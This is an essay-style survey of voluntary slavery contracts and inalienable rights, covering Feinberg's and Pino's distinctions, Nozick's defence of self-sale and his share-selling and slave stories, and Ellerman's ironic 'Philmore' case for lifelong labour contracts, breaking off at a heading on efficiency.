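# Voluntary slavery contracts, inalienable rights and consent to rule by AI

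## What a voluntary slavery contract is and what makes a right inalienable

A voluntary slavery contract, or self-sale contract, is an agreement by which an adult becomes another person's slave or servant for life in return for something of value. David Ellerman (2010), in *Inalienable Rights*, traces the idea to Roman law, under which a free person over twenty could let someone sell him in return for a share of the price. Modern democracies outlaw such contracts, but philosophers and lawyers still argue about them because they raise the question of how much a person can give away by consent. The same question arises when a people hands its self-government to a ruler, and it would arise if people agreed to hand control of their affairs to AI systems, or to the companies and public bodies that run them.

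Suppose A, a healthy adult of sound mind whom nobody is threatening, signs a contract of this kind with B. She pays him $200,000 today, and in return he promises to obey her in everything for the rest of his life, including where he lives, what work he does and when he sleeps. A gives the money to his sister. Three years later he wants to leave, but B says the contract he signed requires him to stay.

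A voluntary slavery contract raises three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the next. The first is whether A may sign the contract or the law should forbid it. The second is whether the contract binds him once he signs, so that he owes B something if he leaves. The third is whether B, or a court acting for her, may use force to keep him there. A person may lawfully promise to come to a friend's dinner, but no court will hear the friend's complaint if he stays at home. An actress who signs for a season and leaves after a month has broken a binding contract and may have to pay for it, but the police will not force her to return to the theatre.

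### What a person can do with a right

Joel Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, blamed two centuries of confusion about inalienable rights on a failure to distinguish alienating a right from other things that can happen to it. Defining each term separately helps avoid this confusion.

To waive a right is to leave it unused, or not to insist on it, while still holding it. Feinberg has a right to go to Boston, and he waives it when he stays at home; he can still go tomorrow. To transfer a right is to pass it to someone else, for a while or for good. A landlord who lets a flat for a year transfers the right to live in it and gets that right back when the lease ends. To alienate a right is to transfer it for good to someone who then holds it in his own name. A woman who sells her bicycle has alienated it, and the buyer may paint it or throw it in a canal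 without owing her an explanation. (Feinberg also speaks of waiving the right to keep one's money by donating it to charity. Since the charity then owns the money, "alienating" fits that case better.)

To delegate a power is to let someone else exercise it on one's behalf while keeping the right to recall it. Someone going abroad might authorise her brother to sell her car. The proceeds belong to her, and she can withdraw his authority at any time before the sale.

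Forfeiture is the loss of a right through wrongdoing, whether or not the holder wants to lose it. Feinberg's example is a negligent motorist who loses his driving licence at a hearing a week after the offence. Feinberg reports that the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke and the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought people could forfeit some natural rights, including the right to life, but could not alienate them.

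A person who signs a voluntary slavery contract tries to alienate his freedom to leave, that is, to give it up permanently. He does not forfeit it, because he has done nothing wrong. He also does more than waive it, because someone who waives that freedom can still change his mind and leave later.

Alienation and delegation can look alike from the outside, because in both cases one person decides and another goes along. They differ in whose name the decider acts and whether the other person can take the power back. Medieval jurists disagreed over which of the two had occurred when, according to their Roman sources, the people yielded all their power to the emperor. As Ellerman recounts, one school read this as a *translatio*, a permanent transfer, and another as a *concessio*, a grant of use that the people could revoke. Both schools agreed that the people had consented, but they disagreed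 about what the people had consented to. The wording of a contract does not settle which one it is. If A's contract called B his "delegate" but gave him no way to dismiss her, it would still be an alienation.

### Two meanings of "inalienable"

People use "inalienable right" to mean either a right that nobody may take from its holder without his consent, or a right that the holder cannot give up even if he consents. Feinberg, working from Webster's dictionary, calls the first kind "indefeasible" and keeps "inalienable" for the second. He thinks that Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine almost certainly meant the second kind. Samuel Adams clearly did, since in a passage that Feinberg quotes, he denied that anyone has the power to give up his freedom and "voluntarily become a slave."

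A right can have either of the two protections without the other. A car's owner may sell it, but nobody may take it without her consent. As Locke and Blackstone understood the right to life, its holder cannot sell it but can lose it against his will by committing murder.

This affects how one reads Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) brought libertarianism into academic philosophy. (Libertarians take individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite.) In a blog post also titled *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman complains that readers often credit Nozick with defending inalienable rights, when he defended only protection against taking without consent, which an ordinary property right already provides. The complaint is fair, at least about the word. In the strict sense, an inalienable right is one that its holder cannot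 transfer even with full consent. The legal theorist Randy Barnett, in a definition quoted by the economist Walter Block, adds that consent is not enough to extinguish such a right either. If A's liberty were inalienable on Barnett's definition, A could neither transfer it to B nor renounce it and leave it with nobody.

"Cannot" needs explaining here, since A can physically sign a contract. Pino (2024), in *The Puzzle of Inalienable Rights*, explains it for legal rights using the terms of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who in 1913 distinguished four legal positions that people loosely call "rights": claims, liberties, powers and immunities. A person has a liberty to do something when he has no duty not to do it. He has a power when he can change someone's legal position, as an owner does by selling or an employer by dismissing. A could therefore be at liberty to sign the contract but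 lack the power to bind himself by it.

Pino then distinguishes strong from weak inalienability. If A's freedom is strongly inalienable, A has no power to dispose of it, so signing the contract has no effect. If it is only weakly inalienable, A has that power but also a duty not to use it. The transfer is valid in principle, though the law may protect him from its effects, for instance by refusing to enforce it or by awarding him compensation.

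"Inalienable" is also ambiguous about how much a right demands of its holder. Pino's example is the minimum wage. A worker's right to it may be inalienable in the sense that he cannot cancel his employer's duty to pay it. It may also be inalienable in the sense that he must actually receive it, so that he has a duty to turn down lower pay and perhaps even a duty to sue. Pino argues that a "right" of this second kind is really a set of duties. Feinberg calls such rights mandatory. He finds them reasonable for children, who are both entitled and required to go to school, but demeaning for adults. A need not have any such duties. If his freedom is inalienable only in the sense that he cannot stop holding it, he may obey B every day until he dies while keeping the right to stop.

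### Owning oneself

Self-ownership is the view that each person has the same rights over himself that an owner has over a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry divides these rights into five kinds. A self-owner may use his own body and keep others from using it. He may transfer these rights to others by sale, rental, gift or loan. Nobody may take these rights from him without his consent. He can demand compensation from someone who uses him without permission, and he can enforce his rights, if necessary by stopping someone who is about to violate them.

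Much of the appeal of self-ownership is that it uses missing consent to explain why assault is wrong and a boxing match is not, or why slavery is wrong and a job is not. A relies on the right to transfer what one owns. The owner of a house may rent it out or sell it. A self-owner who takes a job for a month does something like renting himself out, and A has tried to do something like selling himself.

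Someone can believe in self-ownership and still deny that people may transfer ownership of themselves, or hold that they may rent themselves out but not sell themselves. Peter Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism* defines full self-ownership as full ownership where the owner and the thing owned are the same, and full ownership includes the right to sell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any libertarians accept the logically strongest form of self-ownership, which it traces to Nozick's critic G. A. Cohen, and Nozick himself mentioned self-ownership only once in the book that made it famous. Vallentyne does seem to accept the strongest form, since he explains that involuntary slavery was unjust because the slaves fully owned themselves.

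### Void contracts, damages and specific performance

If A leaves, B's remedy depends on how a court treats the contract. If the court finds it void, the contract never had any legal effect, so A is free to go and B can claim neither his obedience nor what it was worth to her. She might still get her $200,000 back, but only because A has no valid ground for keeping it, not because the court is enforcing his promise.

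If a contract is enforceable only by damages, A can leave but must pay B for doing so. Dagan and Heller argue in *Specific Performance* that the ordinary remedy for breach of contract should be expectation damages, the sum that would put the disappointed party in the position she would have been in if the contract had been performed. Suppose a lifetime of A's obedience was worth $500,000 to B, and she has received $50,000 worth so far. Her expectation damages are $450,000, more than twice what she paid.

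A milder rule would base the amount owed on the price paid. In *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights*, Roderick Long imagines a man who takes 2,000 drachmas to do whatever the buyer wants for the rest of his life. Long thinks that a free country should not permit such contracts, and that the man may quit at any time. But he would have to return the 2,000 drachmas, plus compensation for the time the buyer went without her money, and if he could not pay, he would owe it like any other debt. Under this rule, A would owe $200,000 plus a further sum for the three years' delay.

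Specific performance is a court order to do what one promised rather than pay money for breaking the promise. A judge would order A to return to B's house, and could fine or imprison him if he refused. Only this remedy uses the force of the state to make A obey B.

English and American courts do not grant specific performance for personal services, even short and well-paid ones. According to Krawiec and Oman (2025), in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*, an employer can at best get a negative injunction, which typically forbids the worker to provide the same services elsewhere, and more often has only a claim for money. Krawiec and Oman want to relax the rule where both sides have expressly agreed to specific performance and have roughly equal bargaining power. Their proposal is aimed at executives and entertainers on fixed terms, who usually have their own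 lawyers, and a promise of lifelong obedience falls well outside it.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it if he pays a value set by the state. An entitlement is inalienable to the extent that the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The same house can fall under all three rules. Its owner can turn down a private buyer, the government can take it by compulsory purchase, and a sale he makes while drunk is invalid. Calabresi and Melamed give selling oneself into slavery as a case where the law might choose inalienability.

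Under their scheme, an owner facing compulsory purchase does have a right to his house, but a weaker rule protects it. Ellerman therefore overstates things when he suggests, in his blog post, that a "right" the law could take without consent would be more like a privilege. The scheme also shows how much the choice of remedy matters once a court holds that A's contract binds him. If B's remedy is damages, A can buy his freedom back at a price the court sets. If it is specific performance, he has to buy it from B, who can ask for any sum or refuse to sell.

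### The main positions

Nozick claimed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Block, Vallentyne and Hillel Steiner also accept that a self-owner can do this. In *Voluntary Enslavement*, Larry Alexander (2010) finds the main objections to enforcing long-term service agreements too weak. Other libertarians, including Murray Rothbard, Williamson Evers, Stephan Kinsella, Barnett and Long, hold that no such sale can bind the seller to keep obeying. Ellerman holds that a person cannot in fact transfer his responsible agency to anyone else, whatever he signs.

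## Nozick's argument for allowing self-sale

Nozick's remark about selling oneself into slavery comes three pages before the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He spends most of the book defending a minimal state, which supplies only police, courts and national defence. In the last chapter he argues that such a state would also be the best framework for utopia, because people differ so much in how they want to live. Monks, communists and libertines could each set up their own community, and anyone who disliked one community could move to another.

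Nozick then asks whether this framework should be permanent. A rule that communities must always be voluntary seems to take a choice away, because it prevents people from choosing a society with involuntary communities. He compares this with whether a free system will allow an individual to sell himself into slavery, and answers, "I believe that it would." He adds that other writers disagree.

Nozick gives no argument on that page, but he elaborates on the claim in the next few sentences. He adds that a free system would also let a person commit himself permanently never to make such a sale, and that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." A may sell himself to B, but neither A's father nor a majority of his neighbours may sell him. For the same reason, Nozick wants the framework to be fixed as voluntary, though any individual may use it to contract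 out of it. If every adult did so, he notes, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. Parents therefore cannot sign away their children's freedom. Daniel Layman's *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement* calls the view that a person may enslave himself but nobody else "asymmetry about enslavement."

Nozick does not say whether "allow" means only that people may sign the contract, or also that it binds them and can be enforced. He must mean more than permission to sign, because a contract with no legal effect would not sell anything. In an earlier chapter he supposes that "perhaps the protective associations do not enforce such contracts" (protective associations are private firms that sell protection where there is no state). Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, also cites a passage where Nozick treats the right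 to enforce as a separate right, which suggests that A could owe B obedience without B having any right to bring A back by force. But the utopia passage makes better sense if B can hold A to the sale, because someone who could leave whenever he liked would not have contracted himself out of a voluntary framework.

### The argument in steps

Nozick never sets out an argument for self-sale in one place, but the book contains the parts of one:

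1. Each person owns himself.
2. An owner has the power to transfer what he owns to someone else, completely and for good.
3. Consent removes the wrong in an act that would otherwise violate the consenting person's rights.
4. The state may not override a person's consent for his own good.
5. Therefore, a free society would let a competent adult sell himself into slavery.

In Nozick's argument, A owns himself and can transfer what he owns, so he can sell himself to B. Because he consented, B does not wrong him when she starts giving orders. The state may not rescue him from a bad bargain, since that would be paternalistic.

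Nozick supports self-ownership only indirectly. In the passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* where he uses the term, he is attacking redistributive taxation. If other people decide what work you do and what purposes it serves, he writes, they become part-owners of you. He relies on the reader to find this objectionable and does not show that each person starts out owning himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs a deeper argument of his. A person may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because he himself benefits. When a society makes one person suffer for the good of others, no larger being suffers and then benefits, because there are only separate people, each with one life. Nozick infers that nobody may sacrifice one of them for the rest. Even if the inference is sound, it only protects a person from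 others who would use him without his consent. It does not show that he owns himself as he owns a bicycle, with the power to sell. Nozick admitted early in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that he had no precise theory of the moral basis of rights.

Nozick states the premise about consent in a chapter on when a society should forbid an act and when it should only require compensation. He pictures a line around each person that others may not cross, and says that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." Locke thought that some crossings are wrong even with consent. He held that you cannot make it right for someone else to kill you, because you have no right to kill yourself. Nozick answers with his "nonpaternalistic position" that a person may do anything to himself, or let another do it, unless he has taken on an obligation to a third party not to. This exception may explain how someone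 could rule out selling himself in the future. If A had made a binding promise to his sister never to become a slave, his later consent to become B's slave would not be enough.

Nozick does not defend this position against Locke. He asks readers who disagree to imagine that the chapter covers only the actions for which they accept the position. That is reasonable in a chapter about compensation, but the case for self-sale needs an argument for the ban on paternalism, and he does not give one here.

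Vallentyne observes that Nozick also assumes that rights protect their holders' choices, and never considers that they might protect their holders' interests instead. If A's right not to be hit protects his choices, his consent to a boxing match makes the punches permissible. If it protects his interests, their permissibility depends on whether they are bad for him. Similarly, if A's right to his freedom protected his interests, signing the contract would not settle whether B wrongs him by ruling him for life.

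Nozick holds that a choice can be voluntary even when other people's actions have limited the options, as long as those people acted within their rights. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can marry only each other or stay single. Nozick says that they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve. By this standard A would sell himself voluntarily even if hunger drove him to it, provided that nobody had violated his rights. The argument therefore allows destitute people to sell themselves, as well as eccentric ones, which makes the ban on paternalism harder to accept.

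The utopia chapter gives some support to that ban. Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. If not, officials are badly placed to tell A that life as B's servant is wrong for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* entry, Nozick would also have opposed motorcycle helmet laws, because riders are entitled to take the risk.

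But a rider who regrets going without a helmet can buy one tomorrow. The argument from diversity likewise depends on people being able to change their minds. Nozick compares his framework to a filter, in which people try out communities and leave the ones they dislike, so the bad ones lose members. He even has a central authority enforce each individual's right to leave, though he admits hard cases, such as a member whose community paid for his education on the understanding that he would work there afterwards. Once A cannot leave B, the filter stops working, because A must stay even if he is unhappy. The argument supports letting A obey B for as long as he wants to, but gives no reason to hold him to it for life.

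Consent also stops supporting B's claim over A once A changes his mind. A boxer agrees to take punches for as long as he stays in the ring. When A tries to leave after three years, he no longer agrees, so B has to argue that A gave up his right to refuse when he signed. The case for self-sale therefore depends mainly on the power to transfer rights over oneself.

### Whether owning something includes the power to sell it

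Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, including the rights to use a thing, keep others off it, earn money from it, give it away and sell it. An owner can have most of these rights without the right to sell. A patient owns her prescription painkillers and may take them or throw them away, but she may not sell them. In old English law, the owner of an entailed estate could live on the land and collect the rents, but the entail was meant to keep him from selling it away from his heirs. A person might similarly own himself, with full control over his body and work but no power to give that control to someone else permanently.

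Nozick writes that people think of owning something as possessing rights that are "theoretically separable," and he accepts this view. For example, the neighbours around a house might buy the right to choose its outside colour while the person who lives there keeps the right to decide what happens indoors. If the rights are separable, it doesn't follow from A's owning himself that he can sell himself. That depends on which rights his ownership includes.

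Vallentyne defines full self-ownership to include the right to sell, so if people fully own themselves, it follows that they may sell themselves. But the definition does not show that people fully own themselves, and someone who rejects slavery contracts can say that they own themselves a little less than fully. Nozick does not establish full self-ownership either. Vallentyne notes that Nozick treats all enforceable moral rights as property rights without defending that view. If A's freedom is not property, the rules for selling property may not apply to it.

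Layman argues that one can accept Nozick's self-ownership and still deny that anyone may enslave himself. He traces self-ownership to self-creation, which he says can be historical or continuous. A carpenter can sell a finished table because his work on it is done. If a person owns himself because of past self-creation, he might be able to sell himself in the same way. But if he owns himself because he keeps shaping his own life, selling himself would end the activity that makes him an owner. Layman thinks the continuous reading is better and that the value of continuous self-creation counts against self-enslavement. He does not claim that Nozick contradicts himself, because someone who accepts Nozick's self-ownership can adopt either reading, but has to choose between them.

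Nozick does not think the consent of buyer and seller is always enough to permit a sale. Under the proviso he adapts from Locke, nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, because of what this would do to everyone else. In a footnote, he applies the same proviso to a man whose enemy traps him by buying all the land around him. But the proviso protects people who are not parties to the sale, so it would not stop A from selling himself to B.

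Nozick also comes close to asking whether a person is something anyone can own. Locke held that people own what they make, so Nozick asks why parents do not own their children. He finds Locke's answers weak and says a follower of Locke would have to show either that something about persons prevents their makers from owning them, or that having a child is not the kind of making that creates ownership. If something about persons does rule out ownership by a parent, it might also rule out ownership by a buyer, but Nozick does not consider that possibility in that discussion.

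A defender of self-sale can reply that it is hard to say where the power to transfer rights over oneself should stop. People sell some control over themselves whenever they take a job. If A may sell B the right to choose his working hours, and then the right to choose where he lives, a critic must explain why he may not sell her his few remaining rights too. Nozick's story about selling shares shows how far such sales can go.

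### Selling shares in oneself

Nozick tells the story to show how a modern state could grow out of a minimal one by steps that seem to violate nobody's rights. Some people want more money, so they turn themselves into companies and sell the shares. Each draws up a long list of the rights he has over himself, including the rights to decide what job to try for, what to wear, where to live, and which willing partner to marry. He keeps some and offers the others for sale.

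People first buy the shares as joke presents, then see more serious uses for them. They buy the right to decide whose services a seller may use, which Nozick calls occupational licensing rights, and the right to decide which drugs he may take. They also buy tax rights over his income, draft rights over when he must fight, and the right to requisition parts of his body for people who need transplants. Almost everyone who sells keeps something back, so there are few if any complete slaves. Nozick suggests that perhaps nobody sells himself completely, or perhaps the protective associations do not enforce such contracts.

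Some sellers nevertheless find that one buyer, or a small group, has bought everything they put up for sale, and they feel considerably oppressed. Nozick says that their situation, though some people find it intolerable, is "not unjust," because it arose by voluntary exchanges from a starting point that was not unjust. This follows his general theory of justice, which holds that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. It is hard to see why that theory would cover a man who has sold nearly all his rights but not one who has sold them all.

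Later, people who sell shares forbid their sale to anyone who already holds more than a certain number. Ownership spreads out, and shareholders soon spend most of their time at meetings to decide matters such as one another's hairstyles. After a three-day convention of frantic trading, each person owns exactly one share in each right over every person, including himself. A single meeting can now decide everything for everybody, and only those with at least 100,000 votes, mostly as proxies for others, may attend. Nobody has an identifiable master any more, but Nozick points out that although the power over each individual has changed hands, others still hold as much of it as before.

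Young people join the corporation through a trade that everyone considers perfectly even. In a society of 1,000, a newcomer divides ownership of herself into 1,000 shares and signs them all over to the corporation. In return she gets a one-thousandth share in each of the 1,000 members, including herself. The shares she receives add up to one full ownership, which is what she gave, but she now has only a thousandth of the say over her own life.

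A few young people refuse to sign. Some board members claim that these people tacitly consented by growing up in the corporation's territory, but hardly anyone accepts this. The corporation eventually tells them they may leave, although no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. They may not opt out and stay on their own land. Nozick names the system "demoktesis," or ownership of the people, by the people and for the people, and says that we have arrived at a democratic state.

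A reader who agrees that people may sell such rights, but dislikes the result in Nozick's story, may come to see the modern state as a form of ownership in people. A reader who thinks democracy is nothing like slavery may instead conclude that even the first sale in the story was invalid, because people cannot sell rights over their own marriages or bodies.

### The Tale of the Slave

Right after this story, which begins with consent, Nozick tells another that begins with a slave who has consented to nothing. He asks the reader to imagine being that slave:

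1. A brutal master beats you whenever he likes and calls you out in the middle of the night.
2. He becomes kinder. He beats you only for breaking stated rules, and gives you some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves, and divides things among them according to their needs and merits.
4. He makes you work only three days a week on his land.
5. He lets you work for wages wherever you like, but takes three-sevenths of what you earn. He can change that fraction, call you back in an emergency, and forbid you risky activities such as mountain climbing.
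6. He lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how much to take from everyone's earnings and what to forbid.
7. They let you join their discussions, but not vote.
8. They let you fill in a ballot, which they will look at only if they are tied. They have never yet been tied.
9. They count your vote with theirs, so it decides the matter if the others split evenly and otherwise makes no difference.

Nozick asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave. He comments on the step where the others get the vote. If the master alienates his power over you, so that he cannot take it back, he writes, you have exchanged one master for a master with 10,000 heads. If the master could still take it back, he would only have delegated it, and he would still be your master.

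The philosopher Edward Feser, a former libertarian, objects that the tale omits whether you may leave and what exactly the 10,000 demand of you. Suppose the 10,000 free you, and you then sign a contract to run errands for them at any hour of the night for a year. After a few weeks you hate the job, but they hold you to it. Feser says Nozick would not call you a slave, because you agreed. Nozick must therefore accept that an obligation can be hateful without being slavery. He must also accept that some obligations do not come from consent, since the duty to keep agreements cannot itself rest on an agreement. So a democracy does not necessarily enslave people by imposing duties they hate and never chose. And since democracies let their citizens emigrate, a citizen who stays has consented at least in part. To show that a particular demand amounts to slavery, Nozick would have to specify the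 demand and argue the case separately.

This is a good objection to using the tale against democracy. But Feser goes too far when he says that, for a libertarian, consent is enough to keep an arrangement from being slavery. In the utopia chapter Nozick writes of a man who sells himself "into slavery," so he thinks that a person can consent and still end up a slave. He denies that the buyer wrongs the man. The right to leave is more important here. Feser's errand-runner gets it back after a year, while A never does under his contract with B.

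### Whether Nozick meant it

*The Essential Robert Nozick*, a guide from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, says only "incautious critics" think Nozick's theory lets people sell themselves into slavery. It presents the share story as an allegory of how state power grows, and says slavery is conceptually incompatible with Nozick's understanding of rights as inviolable limits on what anyone may do to a person.

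The guide is right about the share story, where Nozick supposes that perhaps nobody sells himself completely. But its chapter on that story does not address the sentence in the utopia chapter, where Nozick speaks for himself rather than through an allegory. The charge of incompatibility is also weaker than it looks, because Nozick says, in a passage Vallentyne quotes, that people may not be sacrificed or used for other ends "without their consent." A has consented, so B does not cross any limit Nozick states there. One can reasonably think, as Layman does, that inviolable rights ought to rule out self-enslavement, but Layman offers this as an improvement on Nozick and agrees that Nozick explicitly endorsed the opposite. Ellerman also takes Nozick at his word in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)*.

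Nozick says that a free system would allow self-sale, but he never recommends it. His remark about oppressed shareholders shows that he could call an arrangement just and still understand why people found it intolerable.

His later books do not clearly withdraw the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seemed to reject at least some of his earlier libertarianism in *The Examined Life* (1989) and *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). His reasons relied on symbolic utility, roughly the value an action has because of what it stands for. In a 2001 interview, however, he called the rumours of his departure from libertarianism "much exaggerated" and pointed to *Invariances*, published that year. In that book he distinguishes several layers of ethics and says that a society may enforce only the most basic, a set of rights against interference. This view still leaves little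 room for a law that would stop A, for his own good, from signing the contract, but it does not settle whether B could hold him to it.

Layman reports that Nozick said later in life that he had never been convinced by his position on self-sale but could not see how to avoid it. He could have avoided it without giving up self-ownership, by denying that owning oneself includes the power to sell oneself permanently.

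## From hiring labour to buying it for life

Nozick argued for voluntary slavery from self-ownership. Another argument for it is that if ordinary employment is acceptable, as almost everyone believes, selling one's labour for life should be too. *The Libertarian Case for Slavery* (Philmore, 1982), published in a philosophy journal, made this argument and concluded that the law should allow such sales. "J. Philmore" was a pseudonym of Ellerman, who opposes slavery contracts and wrote the article ironically to show how weak the usual objections to them were. By his account, most referees and apparently most readers missed the irony.

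Ellerman took the pseudonym "J. Philmore" from a radical antislavery pamphlet of 1760 whose author is unknown. He believed that people who defend employment will accept almost any argument against selling oneself, however poor, as long as it does not also count against employment. The article leaves out his own objection to slavery contracts, which is that a person cannot transfer responsible agency. It contains hints that he was joking, such as a last sentence that praises libertarianism for laying the moral foundation of "economic and political slavery." The philosopher John Rawls read the article and asked only about the source of its opening quip, that one gets libertarianism from liberalism by letting common sense go to zero. In a 2012 post also titled *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, Ellerman called the article a historically important paper by "one 'J. Philmore'" and still did not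 say that it was ironic.

An argument can be sound even if its author does not believe the conclusion, so Philmore's argument is worth assessing as though he meant it.

### Whether only the length differs

Philmore argues that a worker may sell his labour for a day, a month or a year, and that selling it for life differs mainly in the length of the contract. Anyone who accepts the shorter sales therefore needs a reason to ban the lifelong one. He quotes the classical economist James Mill, who wrote that an employer owns the labour he pays for just as a slave-owner does. For Mill, "the only difference is, in the mode of purchasing": the slave-owner buys all of a man's labour at once, while the employer buys it a piece at a time.

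The owner of a building can let it or sell it, but a worker can only hire himself out. In the economist Paul Samuelson's terms, the law forbids people to capitalise their earning power, meaning that they cannot exchange future earnings for a sum today. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a worker who expects to earn $30,000 a year for forty years has future wages worth about $515,000 now. He may not sell those forty years of work to raise the money, even to buy a house or pay for an operation.

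The contract A signed with B differs from an ordinary job in scope as well as length. An employer decides what A does during working hours, whereas B also decides where A lives and when he sleeps. Philmore avoids this problem by describing a milder contract, in which the worker sells only his labour and keeps his property, his political rights and the safeguards of an ordinary job. His comparison with employment, if it works, therefore supports a job for life but not a promise to obey someone in everything.

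Length can also matter in itself. Over forty years, a worker who takes a job a month at a time decides 480 times whether to carry on, while someone who sells his labour for life decides once. If they choose badly, the first loses a month and the second could lose his whole career. Someone can therefore accept short contracts because they are short. Philmore could correctly reply that nobody can say which extra year turns a long job into servitude, but the law sets a voting age even though nobody can say on which birthday a child becomes fit to vote.

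### Security for cautious people

Philmore uses an idea from Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago school of free-market economics, to explain why anyone would want to sell his labour for life. Knight described wages as a kind of insurance. Confident people take on the risks of a business and guarantee cautious people a fixed income, and in return they keep whatever the work earns. But a wage insures the worker only while he has the job. If he sold his labour for life, the buyer would also bear the risk of slumps, sickness and old age.

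Philmore calls this arrangement "warranteeism," a word he takes from American defenders of slavery. The seller, or warrantee, gets food, clothing and shelter for life, or an equivalent income. Philmore admits that nobody would take this seriously as a description of slavery in the American South. He thinks postwar Japan came closer, because employers kept workers for life without an explicit contract, and either side faced social disapproval for breaking the understanding. He presents warranteeism as a free-market alternative to the welfare state, which makes everyone pay for security whether they want it or not.

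But a worker can buy security without selling his obedience, by paying for a pension or sickness insurance out of his wages, and he can still change jobs. Lifelong support from a single buyer is also only as reliable as that buyer. If B goes bankrupt when A is sixty, A loses his income and his home at once. And since Philmore lets either side break the contract by paying damages, B could pay to dismiss A when he grew old.

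### The objections and Philmore's answers

Locke, Montesquieu and Blackstone condemned slavery by contract. Philmore answers that they objected only to contracts that gave the master power to kill the slave. Locke wrote that people who sold themselves in ancient times did so only into "drudgery," because their masters did not have absolute power. Blackstone called strict slavery impossible but accepted that a master might have a right to someone's "perpetual service." He compared this to an apprenticeship, which usually lasted seven years.

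Philmore reads these writers fairly, and none of them rules out a lifelong contract that limits the master's power. They give less support to Nozick, who wrote of "slavery" without any such limit.

Montesquieu and Blackstone also objected that a sale needs a price. Everything a slave owns belongs to his master, they reasoned, so the buyer gets the money back at once and the seller receives nothing. Philmore replies that the seller receives a lifetime of support and need not give up his property any more than an employee does. This reply is convincing, and even if A's property did pass to B, A's sister would keep the $200,000 he gave her.

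Philmore answers the objection that nobody should be able to make a lifelong personal commitment by saying that people do so when they marry. He adds that a master and slave could end their contract by agreement, while a husband and wife cannot. But California had allowed no-fault divorce since 1970, so one spouse alone could end a marriage there without proving that the other had done wrong. The comparison therefore weakens his argument, because the law had begun to make marriage easier to leave.

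The paternalist objection is that the state should protect people from their own bad judgement. Philmore quotes the economist Carl Christ, who defended the ban on selling oneself by calling freedom "a paramount value." Philmore replies that security is a paramount value too, and asks why it is good judgement to sell one's labour a day at a time, never knowing whether there will be work tomorrow. He responds to the comparison between self-sale and suicide by saying that suicide is irreversible, whereas a seller who regrets the contract can pay damages and leave.

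This last answer works only if the seller really can leave, so Philmore has no reply to a paternalist who objects to a contract that B may uphold by force.

Philmore also dismisses worries about the "quality of the consent" as "procedural fussing" and says little more about them. This is the weakest part of the article. Someone could accept a rich eccentric's right to sell himself and still refuse to uphold a contract that a hungry man signed in one afternoon. Philmore's American precedents make the problem worse because they come from laws that let free Black people enter slavery shortly before the Civil War. He calls those laws racist but never asks how freely anyone used them.

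### Paying to leave

Another objection is that a contract for lifelong service must be void because courts will not order anyone to perform personal services. Philmore replies that courts usually award money for breach of any contract, and that this does not make contracts void. He treats labour too much like other goods, since a court that would order a seller to hand over a house will not order a singer to sing. But he is right that a contract can be valid even if a court would not order anyone to perform it.

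Philmore borrows an example from the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard to show what a seller might owe. A man agrees to work for life in exchange for 10,000 grams of gold, and if he stops, he must return a proportionate amount. Suppose A made this contract and left after ten years of a forty-year working life. If each year counts equally, he has earned 250 grams a year, or 2,500 in all, and owes B the other 7,500. Philmore would add part of whatever B had spent on training him.

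This straight-line rule is generous to A, because B paid in advance and the rule charges A no interest. With interest at 5 per cent a year, A would still owe about 8,960 grams after ten years, much as a homeowner would still owe most of a forty-year mortgage. Expectation damages could be even higher, and could exceed the whole price B paid. Contract theorists disagree about which remedy is right. According to *Holmesian bad man flubs his entrance*, Charles Fried derived expectation damages from the nature of a promise, while other liberal theorists argued just as forcefully for specific performance.

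A contract that A can pay to leave is probably not slavery. A contributor to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, suggests that real slavery requires only that the master have the right to use force against an unwilling slave. B has no such right under Philmore's contract. Philmore calls A's payment "self-manumission," after the old practice of freeing slaves, but a slave in the American South who had saved enough to buy himself still needed his owner's agreement. A can leave first and pay later, whether or not B agrees, so his contract is closer to a job with a very large advance.

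This assumes that A can pay. If he has given the gold to his sister, a court might let him pay in instalments, which Philmore compares to alimony. If he finds a job that pays 500 grams a year and the court takes 250, he will need thirty years to pay off the 7,500 he owes, which is exactly the time he had left to serve. He is still better off than if he had stayed, because he can choose his employer and his home.

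A court might instead cancel the debt, as bankruptcy law often does. That would free A, but buyers would soon stop paying large sums to people who could spend the money and leave. The poorest sellers would get the worst offers, although Philmore meant the contract for people with little property.

The court could also make A work for B until he had paid. He would then be back in her house against his will, even though the court had awarded only money. Rothbard's theory of debt makes this easier to justify. He argues in a Mises Daily article that a borrower who fails to repay a loan has in effect stolen the lender's property. If A's debt counted as theft, a legal system that made thieves work off what they took could send him back to B.

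### The efficiency argument

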